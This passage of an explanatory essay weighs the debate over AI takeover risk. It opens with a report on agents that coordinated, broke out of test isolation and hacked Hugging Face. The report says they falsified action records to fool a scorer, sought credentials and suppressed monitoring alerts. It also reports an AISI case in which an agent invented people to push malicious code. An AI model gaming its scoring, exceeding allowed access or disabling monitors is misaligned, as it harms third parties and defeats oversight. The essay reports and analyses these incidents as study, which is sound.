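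An agent's "motive" here means the reasoning it wrote before acting, which may not fully explain the action. Wijk and colleagues had an AI sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators had no time to check these results carefully. Early coverage, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents wanted to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think learning how the scorer worked mattered more.

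The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few considered alerting a human, but none did. Many tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small successful fakes. These attempts were aimed at fooling the scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about how to deceive people. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others, which is hard to explain if each was pursuing only its own score.

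Much remains unknown, partly because OpenAI set the dates that the investigators could examine, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the agents. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that the model lied to them but couldn't rule this out. They also don't know whether the agents would have fooled the scorer, because many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained.

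### A warning, a blunder or a bad test

Some people see the break-in as an early sign of takeover risk, others as an ordinary failure of engineering and management, and others as a product of strange test conditions. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If companies improve isolation and monitoring | If tasks are solvable and the usual safeguards are on |
|---|---|---|
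| Early sign of takeover risk | Fewer incidents for now, but more capable agents get round the new measures | Agents still break rules when this helps them |
| Engineering and corporate failure | Serious incidents mostly stop, even as models improve | Careless companies still have incidents |
| Product of test conditions | Little changes outside tests, where there was little to stop | The behaviour mostly disappears |

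One of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and says it may be the last one we get. The attack supports two premises of the takeover argument: that AI systems will seek power because it helps them achieve other goals, and that human oversight will fail to stop them. Nobody told the agents to collect passwords, but 66 of the 100 showed a general interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure.

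However, Thorstad's distinction between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity applies here too. The agents wanted access in order to score well on a test. One important coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it proved unhelpful for the test. When Hugging Face revoked their access, some of the remaining agents noted this and waited. One agent asked the others about emailing a dataset's owner to request access, but dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering. An AI trying to take over the world would presumably have been harder to deter.

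California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames OpenAI for the Hugging Face hack. His lawsuit of 16 November calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive, and asks a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying the attack was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, joined colleagues from other states in criticising OpenAI, and said the company had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool could attack another firm.

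Judging by OpenAI's own timeline, a more careful company would probably have prevented the break-in. Agents were leaving each other messages in May, and an internal team noticed. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in an ExploitGym test, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. Agents caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests three days later.

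But carelessness doesn't explain why the agents attacked anyone. A company can be at fault for carelessness and also have dangerous agents. Bonta's complaint makes both points, since it accuses OpenAI of developing models that cheat, deceive their monitors and attack third parties. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has found the same problem. If so, one company's bad management can't be the whole explanation. In support of OpenAI's claim, The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

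The test was strange because OpenAI had told agents to hack, switched off some safeguards and given many of them impossible tasks. On LessWrong, commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that the impossible tasks were a major cause of the agents' behaviour and that developers should stop using ExploitGym. But the first messages in May came from agents that were not doing hacking tests. One needed a protein database file that it couldn't open. An agent can therefore start looking for a way round the rules without being told to hack, though an impossible task may be enough to prompt it.

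The best evidence on this comes from an incident the same month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with several models, again with some safeguards off, but this time with internet access given deliberately. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but a human reviewer refused.

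The behaviour occurred in ten of 122 runs. Nine of the ten seem to have involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in only 43 runs, a rate of about one in five for that model. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that there was no permitted solution, but others behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly, which suggests that impossible tasks don't explain every case. AISI warns that it doesn't yet know when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and that it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Since then, according to Boone, OpenAI has reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

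The three explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of what happened. Impossible tasks gave many agents a reason to look for a way round the rules, something in their training left them willing to do what they knew was forbidden, and weak security let them succeed. The takeover argument depends mostly on the agents' willingness to break rules, which the investigators were least able to explain.

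### Do the evaluators belong to the same community?

Critics of the AI safety community can object that the people who report this behaviour went looking for it. METR and Redwood belong to that community by almost any definition. Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy, which has funded Redwood. If funders select people who already worry about takeover, as the critics say, those people may see the beginnings of a takeover where others would see a software fault.

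One test of this objection is whether people with other interests report the same findings. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face was the victim, and it didn't need a theory of AI to detect the attack. OpenAI has confirmed that its models got past their isolation and attacked another company, although this admission exposed it to lawsuits, and it hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its main findings. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspect that the incidents were publicity stunts to show how powerful the developers' tools were. AI companies do like to look powerful, but a publicity stunt wouldn't normally involve a crime against another company.

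AISI is a less independent source. Its job is to find dangerous behaviour, OpenAI and Anthropic help to pay for its alignment research fund, and it plans to have METR review the incident. But it had to admit that its own agents had targeted members of the public and that it had no monitoring designed to catch this as it happened. The state attorneys general have no obvious reason to promote fears of takeover, though they are making accusations to win a case, and Bonta relies partly on what OpenAI has published.

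Academics have added the least. Many contributors to the *International AI Safety Report* work at universities, but others come from organisations close to the safety community, such as Forethought and Apollo Research, and Gebru has placed the report's chair, Bengio, in the TESCREAL bundle. Readers therefore can't treat the report as an assessment from outside that community. University researchers can't easily check METR's conclusions, because OpenAI holds the transcripts.

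The agents communicated without permission, left their test environment and broke into a real company. Organisations with good reasons to deny or minimise this have confirmed it, so the basic facts don't depend on trusting the AI safety community. The account of why the agents did it comes largely from three investigators and the AI that read the transcripts for them. Shared assumptions could have affected that account, but people trying to make a takeover look likely would be unlikely to report that the agents wanted to pass a test and rarely tried to deceive humans.

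The investigators also faced pressure in the opposite direction, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues write that fear of discouraging future investigations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Several LessWrong readers thought the investigation was far too narrow, and one said that nobody should call it independent. OpenAI could answer both kinds of critic by giving the same transcripts to a team that doubts the takeover argument. If that team found the same motives, the investigators' background would matter much less.

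### What the incidents say about other dangers

This evidence makes takeover look more possible than it did in 2025, but it helps much less with dividing the risk between takeover, misuse and concentration of power. Agents that can break into a company without being asked can also do so on request, and Bengio and colleagues had already found that criminals and groups linked to states were using AI in real cyberattacks. The message board is also relevant to the risk of tyranny, because hundreds of agents took orders from a few coordinators and some sacrificed their own tasks when asked, a kind of obedience that a dictator would value.

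Suppose a woman puts the risk of takeover at 4 percent and the risks of catastrophic misuse and permanent tyranny at 2 percent each, so takeover is half of her total. After reading about the Hugging Face incident, she raises takeover to 6 percent. If she also raises the other two to 3 percent each, because people could direct the same agents, she is much more worried about AI, but takeover is still half of the total. If she thinks the incident is stronger evidence about agents acting on their own and raises the other two to only 2.5 percent each, takeover's share rises to about 55 percent.

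People also tend to fit such incidents into what they already believe. The article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the break-in as an example of why it was needed. Their draft was dated 13 July, before the public had heard of the break-in.

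## The claim that takeover talk diverts attention, and experiments that test it

Two members of the US Congress worked on an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, and many AI ethics scholars would ask what they could have worked on instead. According to the diversion claim, people have limited time, money and outrage, and talk of takeover uses up some that would otherwise go to people AI already harms. The claim is about effects, so newspapers, budgets and laws are better evidence on it than anyone's background.

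### The critics' case

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media so that people can recognise it, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because it encourages people to hold software responsible for what its builders do.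 They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

80,000 Hours ranks the last harm on their list just below loss of control, so the two camps' lists overlap.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, make the same complaint through individual cases. They begin with a meeting in late 2023 at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asked a room of experts for their p(doom) and got answers from 0 to 90 percent. They then turn to Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters because face-recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence to footage of a thief. Detroit police also held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for eleven hours after a similar false match. Another of their examples is teenagers using apps to make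 fake nude pictures of classmates. Bender and Hanna call talk of p(doom) "a ruse" that leaves people too distracted to notice such things. Calling it a ruse is a claim about intentions, and whether it actually distracts people is a separate question, since a ruse can fail.

Nature's editors wrote in 2023 that people should "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes this line.

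The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, made a more political argument in a 2025 chapter on the mythology of AGI. It argued that presenting AGI as always about to arrive gives people a reason to put off every other problem. Its example is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate impact of data centres on the grounds that AI has the best chance of solving climate change. AI Now thinks warnings about existential risk help the industry much as boasts do, by making AI look all-powerful, which attracts customers and feeds an arms race with China. It thinks the warnings also reduce the policy debate to whether to speed up or slow down, which leaves out people such as nurses who want a say in how their hospital uses AI.

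AI Now said that talk of AGI hid how shallow current models were, a claim that is harder to maintain after the break-in at Hugging Face. But the political argument that takeover talk diverts attention doesn't depend on current models being shallow, because a real danger can also draw attention away from other problems.

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro give the most detailed account of how diversion would work in *Whose Safety?*, published in November 2026. Leading AI developers publish frameworks naming the capabilities that would make them add safeguards. Nearly all of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a model that disadvantages Black users in housing or hiring, though Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discrimination. Companies then build tests for the dangers in their frameworks, and those tests influence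 which research gets funded and published.

Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that the modern West treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. They conclude that whether people call a harm a "catastrophe" or a "bias" depends on whom it hurts, not how severe it is.

Takeover talk could draw public attention, research money or lawmaking away from other problems, or it could make companies less accountable. We can infer little about the other effects from evidence about one, and only the effect on public attention has been tested in a proper experiment.

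### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories about AI doom make people care less about present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ.

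Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how the ratings of people who read existential headlines differed from those of the control group. The first result comes from the February or May experiment, and the repeat from June.

| What people rated | Scale | First result | Repeat |
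|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, if it happens | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and even if the headlines had no effect, that many tests would produce three or four apparent effects by chance.

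The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm too. The exception is the drop of 0.42 in the bottom row, which the critics would predict. It only just missed significance after the correction. The drop didn't reappear in June, when more people took part and everyone rated every kind of outcome. The June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 on a ten-point scale. If doomsday headlines make individual readers care less about present harms, the effect is probably very small.

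People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This fits the later polls in which Americans worried more about what people would do with AI than about AI acting on its own.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about what people would give up, because a participant can give every item a high rating. Diversion involves choosing one concern over another, so a better test would give each participant $100 to divide between a group that helps victims of false arrest and a group that works on controlling AI, and see whether the headlines changed the split. The first two experiments did ask people to rank risks and to say whether they would sign a petition, which is closer to a choice, but the published test of distraction is based on the ratings.

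The experimenters also chose what everyone read, whereas in real life editors do. If a newspaper runs a story about extinction instead of one about Robert Williams, its readers never hear of him, and an experiment on readers' reactions can't detect that loss. Showing people five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of three years of headlines, or reveal what a senator or a foundation's board will do.

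### What newspapers cover

Counts of news coverage can show what editors choose to cover. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined English-language coverage of AI in 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, and sorted the risks into six categories. Societal risks received the most coverage, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks ranked fifth in most regions and fourth in Europe. Journalists also seem to focus more on tangible harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that misinformation ranks seventh among the risks mentioned in academic papers but is more prominent in the news.

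General alarm about AI did grow after ChatGPT came out. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of articles using language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent, and that explicit warnings became up to three times as common. But many of these articles mentioned "AI risks" without specifying them, so readers could have thought of a rogue machine or a biased one.

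Existential risk hasn't come to dominate the news. But these counts can't show how much coverage present harms would have had without it, and they give a front-page article the same weight as one on page twenty. The environment came last of the six categories, so it has the best claim to being neglected. Eye magazine quotes a passage in which Bender and Hanna say they would expect people concerned about humanity's future to be working as hard as possible on decarbonisation. The ranking supports them on the neglect of the environment, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction is the reason for it.

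### Research and the money for it

Silva and Oduro's main evidence is a count of papers. They collected 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and used language models to classify them by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 a year, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of the yearly total, and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

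Ethics papers also increased over the same period, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all accepted papers rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent, so safety does not appear to have displaced ethics overall. The ten conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so both fields had room to grow. There may have been some displacement at the machine-learning and language conferences, where the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 percent. Ethics might also have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable, but a count of papers can't show that.

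They also found that interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and training models to behave as intended make up 72 percent of the safety papers. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent, are mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. The boom in safety research at these conferences has therefore included little research about catastrophe, which is awkward for both sides. The count leaves out workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the work on takeover appears, so the true share is probably higher.

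Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race in their abstracts, and none mentions Black communities. Silva and Oduro had told their classifier to put most studies of social bias under ethics, which partly explains these low numbers. They therefore also checked the language of all 254 papers that focus on race, whatever their category, and found that only three described the harm in terms of safety.

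This is good evidence that safety researchers leave race out, but not that they take resources away from work on it. The number of papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 over those six years, and their share of all papers rose slightly. The exclusion still has a drawback. Several of the papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. These papers framed this as an ethics problem, so the people who design such filters may never read about it.

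The gap in philanthropic money is much larger than the gap in papers. The funders on Manifund's list gave $566 million to AI safety in 2025. In October of that year, ten foundations, including MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, for AI that serves the public. AI ethics also gets money from other sources, but safety clearly has more.

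Whether this is diversion depends on where the money would have gone otherwise. Most of it came from Coefficient Giving, whose other causes include malaria, farm animals and pandemics. Money that Coefficient didn't spend on AI safety would probably have gone to something such as mosquito nets before audits of face-recognition software. If work on takeover is drawing money away from anyone here, it is mostly from people in poor countries, whom the AI ethics texts hardly mention in this connection.

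Public money is a better place to look for diversion, because a government agency has one budget and one staff. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics can fairly cite this narrowing, but the government justified it mainly by crime and national security, including chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Because these are forms of misuse, the change is poor evidence that worry about takeover drew attention away from bias.

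### Laws and company accountability

Politicians' time is probably the scarcest resource in this dispute. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* special issue, told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?" A congressional office with two people working on technology can't follow every subject, so a fellow with a strong interest in catastrophic risk may well change what the office works on.

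The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 fits this worry. Three of its four discussions of risk were about misuse, sudden advances and loss of control, and only one was about democracy, rights and fairness. But President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered discrimination, privacy and jobs as well as safety tests for the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, which set back both camps.

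Laws and settlements since existential risk became a regular topic in politics don't show it displacing concern about AI's present harms. Silva and Oduro cite California's SB 53 and a similar New York law as signs of the shift towards catastrophic risk. But California's rules against discrimination by automated hiring tools took effect two days after the governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, which is the harm to teenagers that Bender and Hanna describe. Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone because of a face match alone.

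A handful of laws is weak evidence, because people can pick examples that suit their argument. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses a collection of more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, each scored for how extensively it covers 24 kinds of risk. A researcher could use scores like these to test more systematically whether coverage of discrimination fell in the years when coverage of loss of control rose.

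*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) summarises Thorstad's version of the worry. Thorstad, the philosopher who disputes the argument from instrumental convergence, says technology companies talk about existential risk to seem concerned with safety, which eases the pressure on them to deal with nearer harms. Gebru and colleagues add that talk of digital minds shifts blame from builders to machines.

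The Hugging Face attack partly tested this last idea, that talk of autonomous AI protects companies. The agents acted in ways nobody had asked for, so such talk should have been especially likely to protect OpenAI. Yet California's attorney general sued the company over the attack, and used the danger of autonomous agents as a reason to hold their builder responsible. One lawsuit can't settle the matter, and a company whose product discriminates quietly may still escape notice.

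The lack of thresholds for racial harm in companies' frameworks is harder to interpret. Companies wrote the first frameworks because they were worried about catastrophes, so without that worry there might be no frameworks. Discrimination in hiring and housing is also already illegal in the United States. But a law usually lets victims complain after the event, while a threshold could stop a company from releasing the model. Silva and Oduro are right that Black users lack that earlier protection.

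### Whether the two causes compete

People in AI safety usually reply that attention to one danger of AI need not come at the expense of others. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, suggests that someone who starts worrying about one danger often goes on to worry about others. The post relies on Hoes and Gilardi, whose results give this view some support. Gilardi says in a University of Zurich press release that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

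Senator Bernie Sanders worries about both existential risk and job losses from AI. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, an episode of their podcast, treat his panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" as the latest step in a descent into doomerism. But Sanders had published a report on AI and job losses in October 2025, and he has kept talking about workers since.

Some measures also serve both aims. If a company has to disclose how it trained a model, outsiders can look for stolen data and for signs that training taught the model to deceive. Independent audits, reports of serious incidents and legal liability also help with both, and Gebru and colleagues called for several of these measures in 2023. Other measures serve only one aim. Keeping advanced chips out of China doesn't help a worker whom an algorithm has wrongly dismissed, and a filter for dangerous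 text can make a chatbot worse for speakers of some dialects.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that people should define AI safety broadly, as any work to prevent harm from AI. This would remove the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics, since much of AI ethics, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation, would count as AI safety.

One of their reasons is that the technical problems are often the same. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. The methods for studying models also mostly don't depend on the size of the harm. Two teams could run almost identical experiments, and under the narrow definition only the team that mentions future superhuman systems would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard this as gatekeeping, because the researchers who mention such systems will mostly be those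 who already worry about catastrophe. They recommend that the two kinds of research appear at the same conferences and that AI companies stop separating their "ethics" and "safety" teams.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's other reason is practical. They argue that funders and governments would prevent more harm by judging every project on how much harm it would prevent than by automatically putting catastrophes first. They answer the objection that work on catastrophes would suffer by saying that such work would still come first if it deserved to, though they suspect that it doesn't.

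This is sensible, but people would still disagree about how to rank the harms. A longtermist who counts 10¹⁶ future people would still put preventing takeover first, and an ethics researcher who thinks takeover is impossible would still put it last. The wider definition also leaves out some of what the critics care about most. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions about power and legitimacy, such as who has the right to decide what gets built, don't fit naturally into the language of preventing harm. Silva and Oduro similarly fear that people will read their findings as a reason to absorb research on race into safety on safety's existing terms.

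Settling the dispute over priorities requires an estimate of how likely takeover is, and proof of diversion wouldn't provide one. A critic might prove that worry about takeover had diverted millions of dollars from the victims of biased software. To show that the money should have gone to the victims, the critic would still have to argue that takeover is very unlikely, or that the money does little to prevent it.

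## Accusations about persons and motives

Most people can't estimate the chance of an AI takeover themselves and have to decide whom to believe, so accusations about character and motive matter a lot in this dispute. By September 2026, both academics and the White House were making them.

### When facts about a speaker matter

A researcher's published p(doom) is partly testimony. Its weight as evidence depends on how much more likely the researcher is to give that figure if the danger is real than if it isn't.

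Suppose a man thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new bridge is unsafe, and an engineer then tells him that it is. If the engineer would condemn 90 percent of unsafe bridges and only 10 percent of safe ones, the man should raise his estimate to 50 percent. Now suppose a rival builder has bribed the engineer, who would therefore condemn 80 percent of safe bridges and still 90 percent of unsafe ones. The man should then raise his estimate only to about 11 percent. The bribe makes the warning very weak evidence, but it gives the man no reason to think the bridge is safer than he thought before the warning.

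If an engineer bribed to condemn a building hands over photographs of cracks, the bribe matters much less, because the owner can look at the cracks. It still matters a little, since the engineer may have left out photographs of sound concrete. Similarly, anyone who rejects the takeover argument has to say which premise is wrong, but it is reasonable to ask what a committed believer might have left out. Some premises also depend on technical judgements about training that most readers can't make, so those readers have to trust the people who make them.

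### The cult accusation

In December 2025 Torres published an essay called *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult*. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), Torres repeats the charge and calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, in *Let’s Be Evil* (2026), quote Gebru's similar description of effective altruists as "a dangerous cult rooted in eugenics".

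The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* gives the usual evidence for the label: a castle in the Czech Republic, a manor house near Oxford, widespread polyamory, and a 2023 report in *Time* about sexual harassment and abuse. The manor cost £15 million, which by the magazine's calculation could have saved 3,458 people from malaria. The spending is a fair complaint about a movement devoted to spending money well, and the harassment is a serious matter for the people who suffered it, but neither changes the chance that an AI system will take over.

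Calling the community a cult would bear on its emphasis on takeover if it meant that members believe whatever their leaders tell them and can't safely disagree. A thousand members agreeing would then be little better evidence than one leader's opinion. Some of the insiders McLean interviewed complained of hero worship and deference, which supports part of the charge. But others in the same small group rejected the standard takeover story under their own names, and Open Philanthropy gave prize money to people who attacked it, which a cult would be unlikely to do. The community is too insular, but "cult" exaggerates that problem and confuses it with complaints about castles.

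Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses "AI cult" for a different group, led by billionaires such as Musk. Its members expect superintelligence to solve all of humanity's problems and hope to merge their minds with it. Maréchal thinks they want to replace democracy with rule by a rich few, and wants policymakers to stop betting the economy on their beliefs.

This accusation is mostly against people in a hurry to build AGI. The danger Maréchal describes is concentration of human power, so a reader who accepted the whole essay would probably assign more of the total risk to tyranny and less to takeover. Maréchal also objects that politicians now take for granted that AI is the most transformative technology of all time. That assumption is worth questioning, and it could be false even if nobody who holds it belongs to a cult.

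### Bostrom's email

In 1996 Bostrom, then in his early twenties, wrote to the Extropians' mailing list about the merits of stating things bluntly. His example was the statement that Black people are more stupid than white people. He said that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and he went on to use a racial slur.

Bostrom posted an apology in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the list's archive. He said that he completely repudiated the email, that it had not represented his views even when he wrote it, and that he had apologised on the list within a day. He also said he would leave it to others to decide whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups. Many readers, including some effective altruists, thought this made the apology much worse. By his account, Oxford University investigated and told him in August 2023 that it considered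 the apology sincere and did not consider him a racist.

Critics use Bostrom's email to argue that the eugenics in transhumanism's past survived among the founders of AI safety. The email is good evidence of what he was willing to write at that age, and it makes his later passage about a "less brainy" humanity harder to read as an idle remark. It is also a reason to be wary of his judgement about what kinds of people a good future should contain.

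The email could bear on the likelihood of takeover only through the idea of intelligence. But the argument that takeover is likely needs only systems that are good enough at things such as hacking, planning and persuasion. OpenAI's agents, for example, were good enough at hacking to get into Hugging Face. If the argument needed a single scale for ranking all minds, as people have used IQ to rank races, the history of that scale would be a reason to examine the argument very closely.

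### Bankman-Fried's fraud

A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 of defrauding customers and others of billions of dollars, and he is serving a 25-year sentence. Torres recounts that Bankman-Fried had lunch in 2012 with William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, who persuaded him to earn as much as possible in order to give it away. Bankman-Fried later worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism before he went into cryptocurrency. Torres says MacAskill and others told the public that Bankman-Fried lived modestly while he had a $35 million penthouse and flew on private jets.

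Torres concludes that effective altruism "produced" Bankman-Fried. In an earlier Truthdig article, *Fraud, Lies, Exploitation and Eugenic Fantasies*, Torres uses the movement's scandals to argue that it mainly makes rich people feel good about being rich. Conservatives use Bankman-Fried to criticize Anthropic. Strom (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, is right about the financial connection at least, because FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022.

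A donor's crimes don't change how likely AI is to seize power, but they do bear on how far to trust the people who vouched for him. *Time* reported in 2023 that colleagues had warned leading effective altruists about Bankman-Fried years before FTX collapsed. People connected with the Future Fund asked the world to trust their sense of what might go wrong, yet hardly any of them had foreseen the danger to the fund itself, as the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out just after the collapse.

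This fairly counts against them as forecasters, though it is only one case, and Bankman-Fried was working hard to deceive them. But it does not support the charge that the safety community sees danger where there is none, because here the community missed a real danger close to it. Cowen's point is a reason to give the community's estimates less weight, but not to think the true figure is lower.

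### Who belongs to the movement

Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of effective altruists in which 68.8 percent of respondents were male, 75 percent were white and 70 percent leaned left. Their average age was 32.4. The survey covered effective altruists in general, most of whom don't work on AI, so it is only a rough guide to the safety community.

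Left-wing critics use such figures to argue that comfortable people overlook harms to others, while conservatives use them to portray a left-leaning elite. The left's argument has some bearing on priorities, because people with similar lives may share blind spots. Silva and Oduro found that hardly any safety papers mentioned race, which looks like a blind spot about discrimination and could lead the whole community to give it too little attention.

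It is much harder to use these figures to explain why the community ranks takeover above misuse and tyranny. A young white man has no obvious reason to fear a rogue AI more than a dictator, and many young men in the technology industry think the idea of AI takeover is ridiculous. Showing that demographics explain the ranking would require comparing people of the same age, sex and profession inside and outside the community.

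Some writers ridicule AI safety researchers instead of citing figures. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines governments ignoring aviation experts in sensible trousers and instead paying recent graduates and bloggers with "creative facial hair" to study drones. These "Drone Safety Researchers" worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and use drones to wipe out humanity.

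The analogy's point about track records is relevant, though the facial hair is not. Aviation experts can study real collisions, so outsiders can check their record, but nobody has a record of predicting AI takeovers. The rest of the analogy works only if takeover is about as likely as dogs growing thumbs, and the two sides disagree about how likely it is. The comparison with dogs was also weak when the essay was published, because AI had broken into a company two months earlier, in the Hugging Face attack.

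### The Trump administration's campaign

The warnings that set off the campaign came from the industry. On Saturday 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon agreed, and share prices fell as the alarm spread. According to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, Trump responded on Sunday, during a visit to Ireland, by calling people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force.

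On Monday he published six posts on his social network. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) quotes him as saying he was "breaking another Hoax", the claim that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World". He called this even wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia and "the Global Warming Scam". He also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

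The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles. According to *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu 2026), Huang took the call in the middle of an interview, and Trump addressed thousands of investors and executives by speakerphone. "The AI will not be taking over the rest of the world," he told them, according to Scribner. "The whole thing is a hoax."

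The Pentagon then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety come from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes another post two days later, from an account linked to the department, that showed Trump with a raised fist in front of the Pentagon and declared that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

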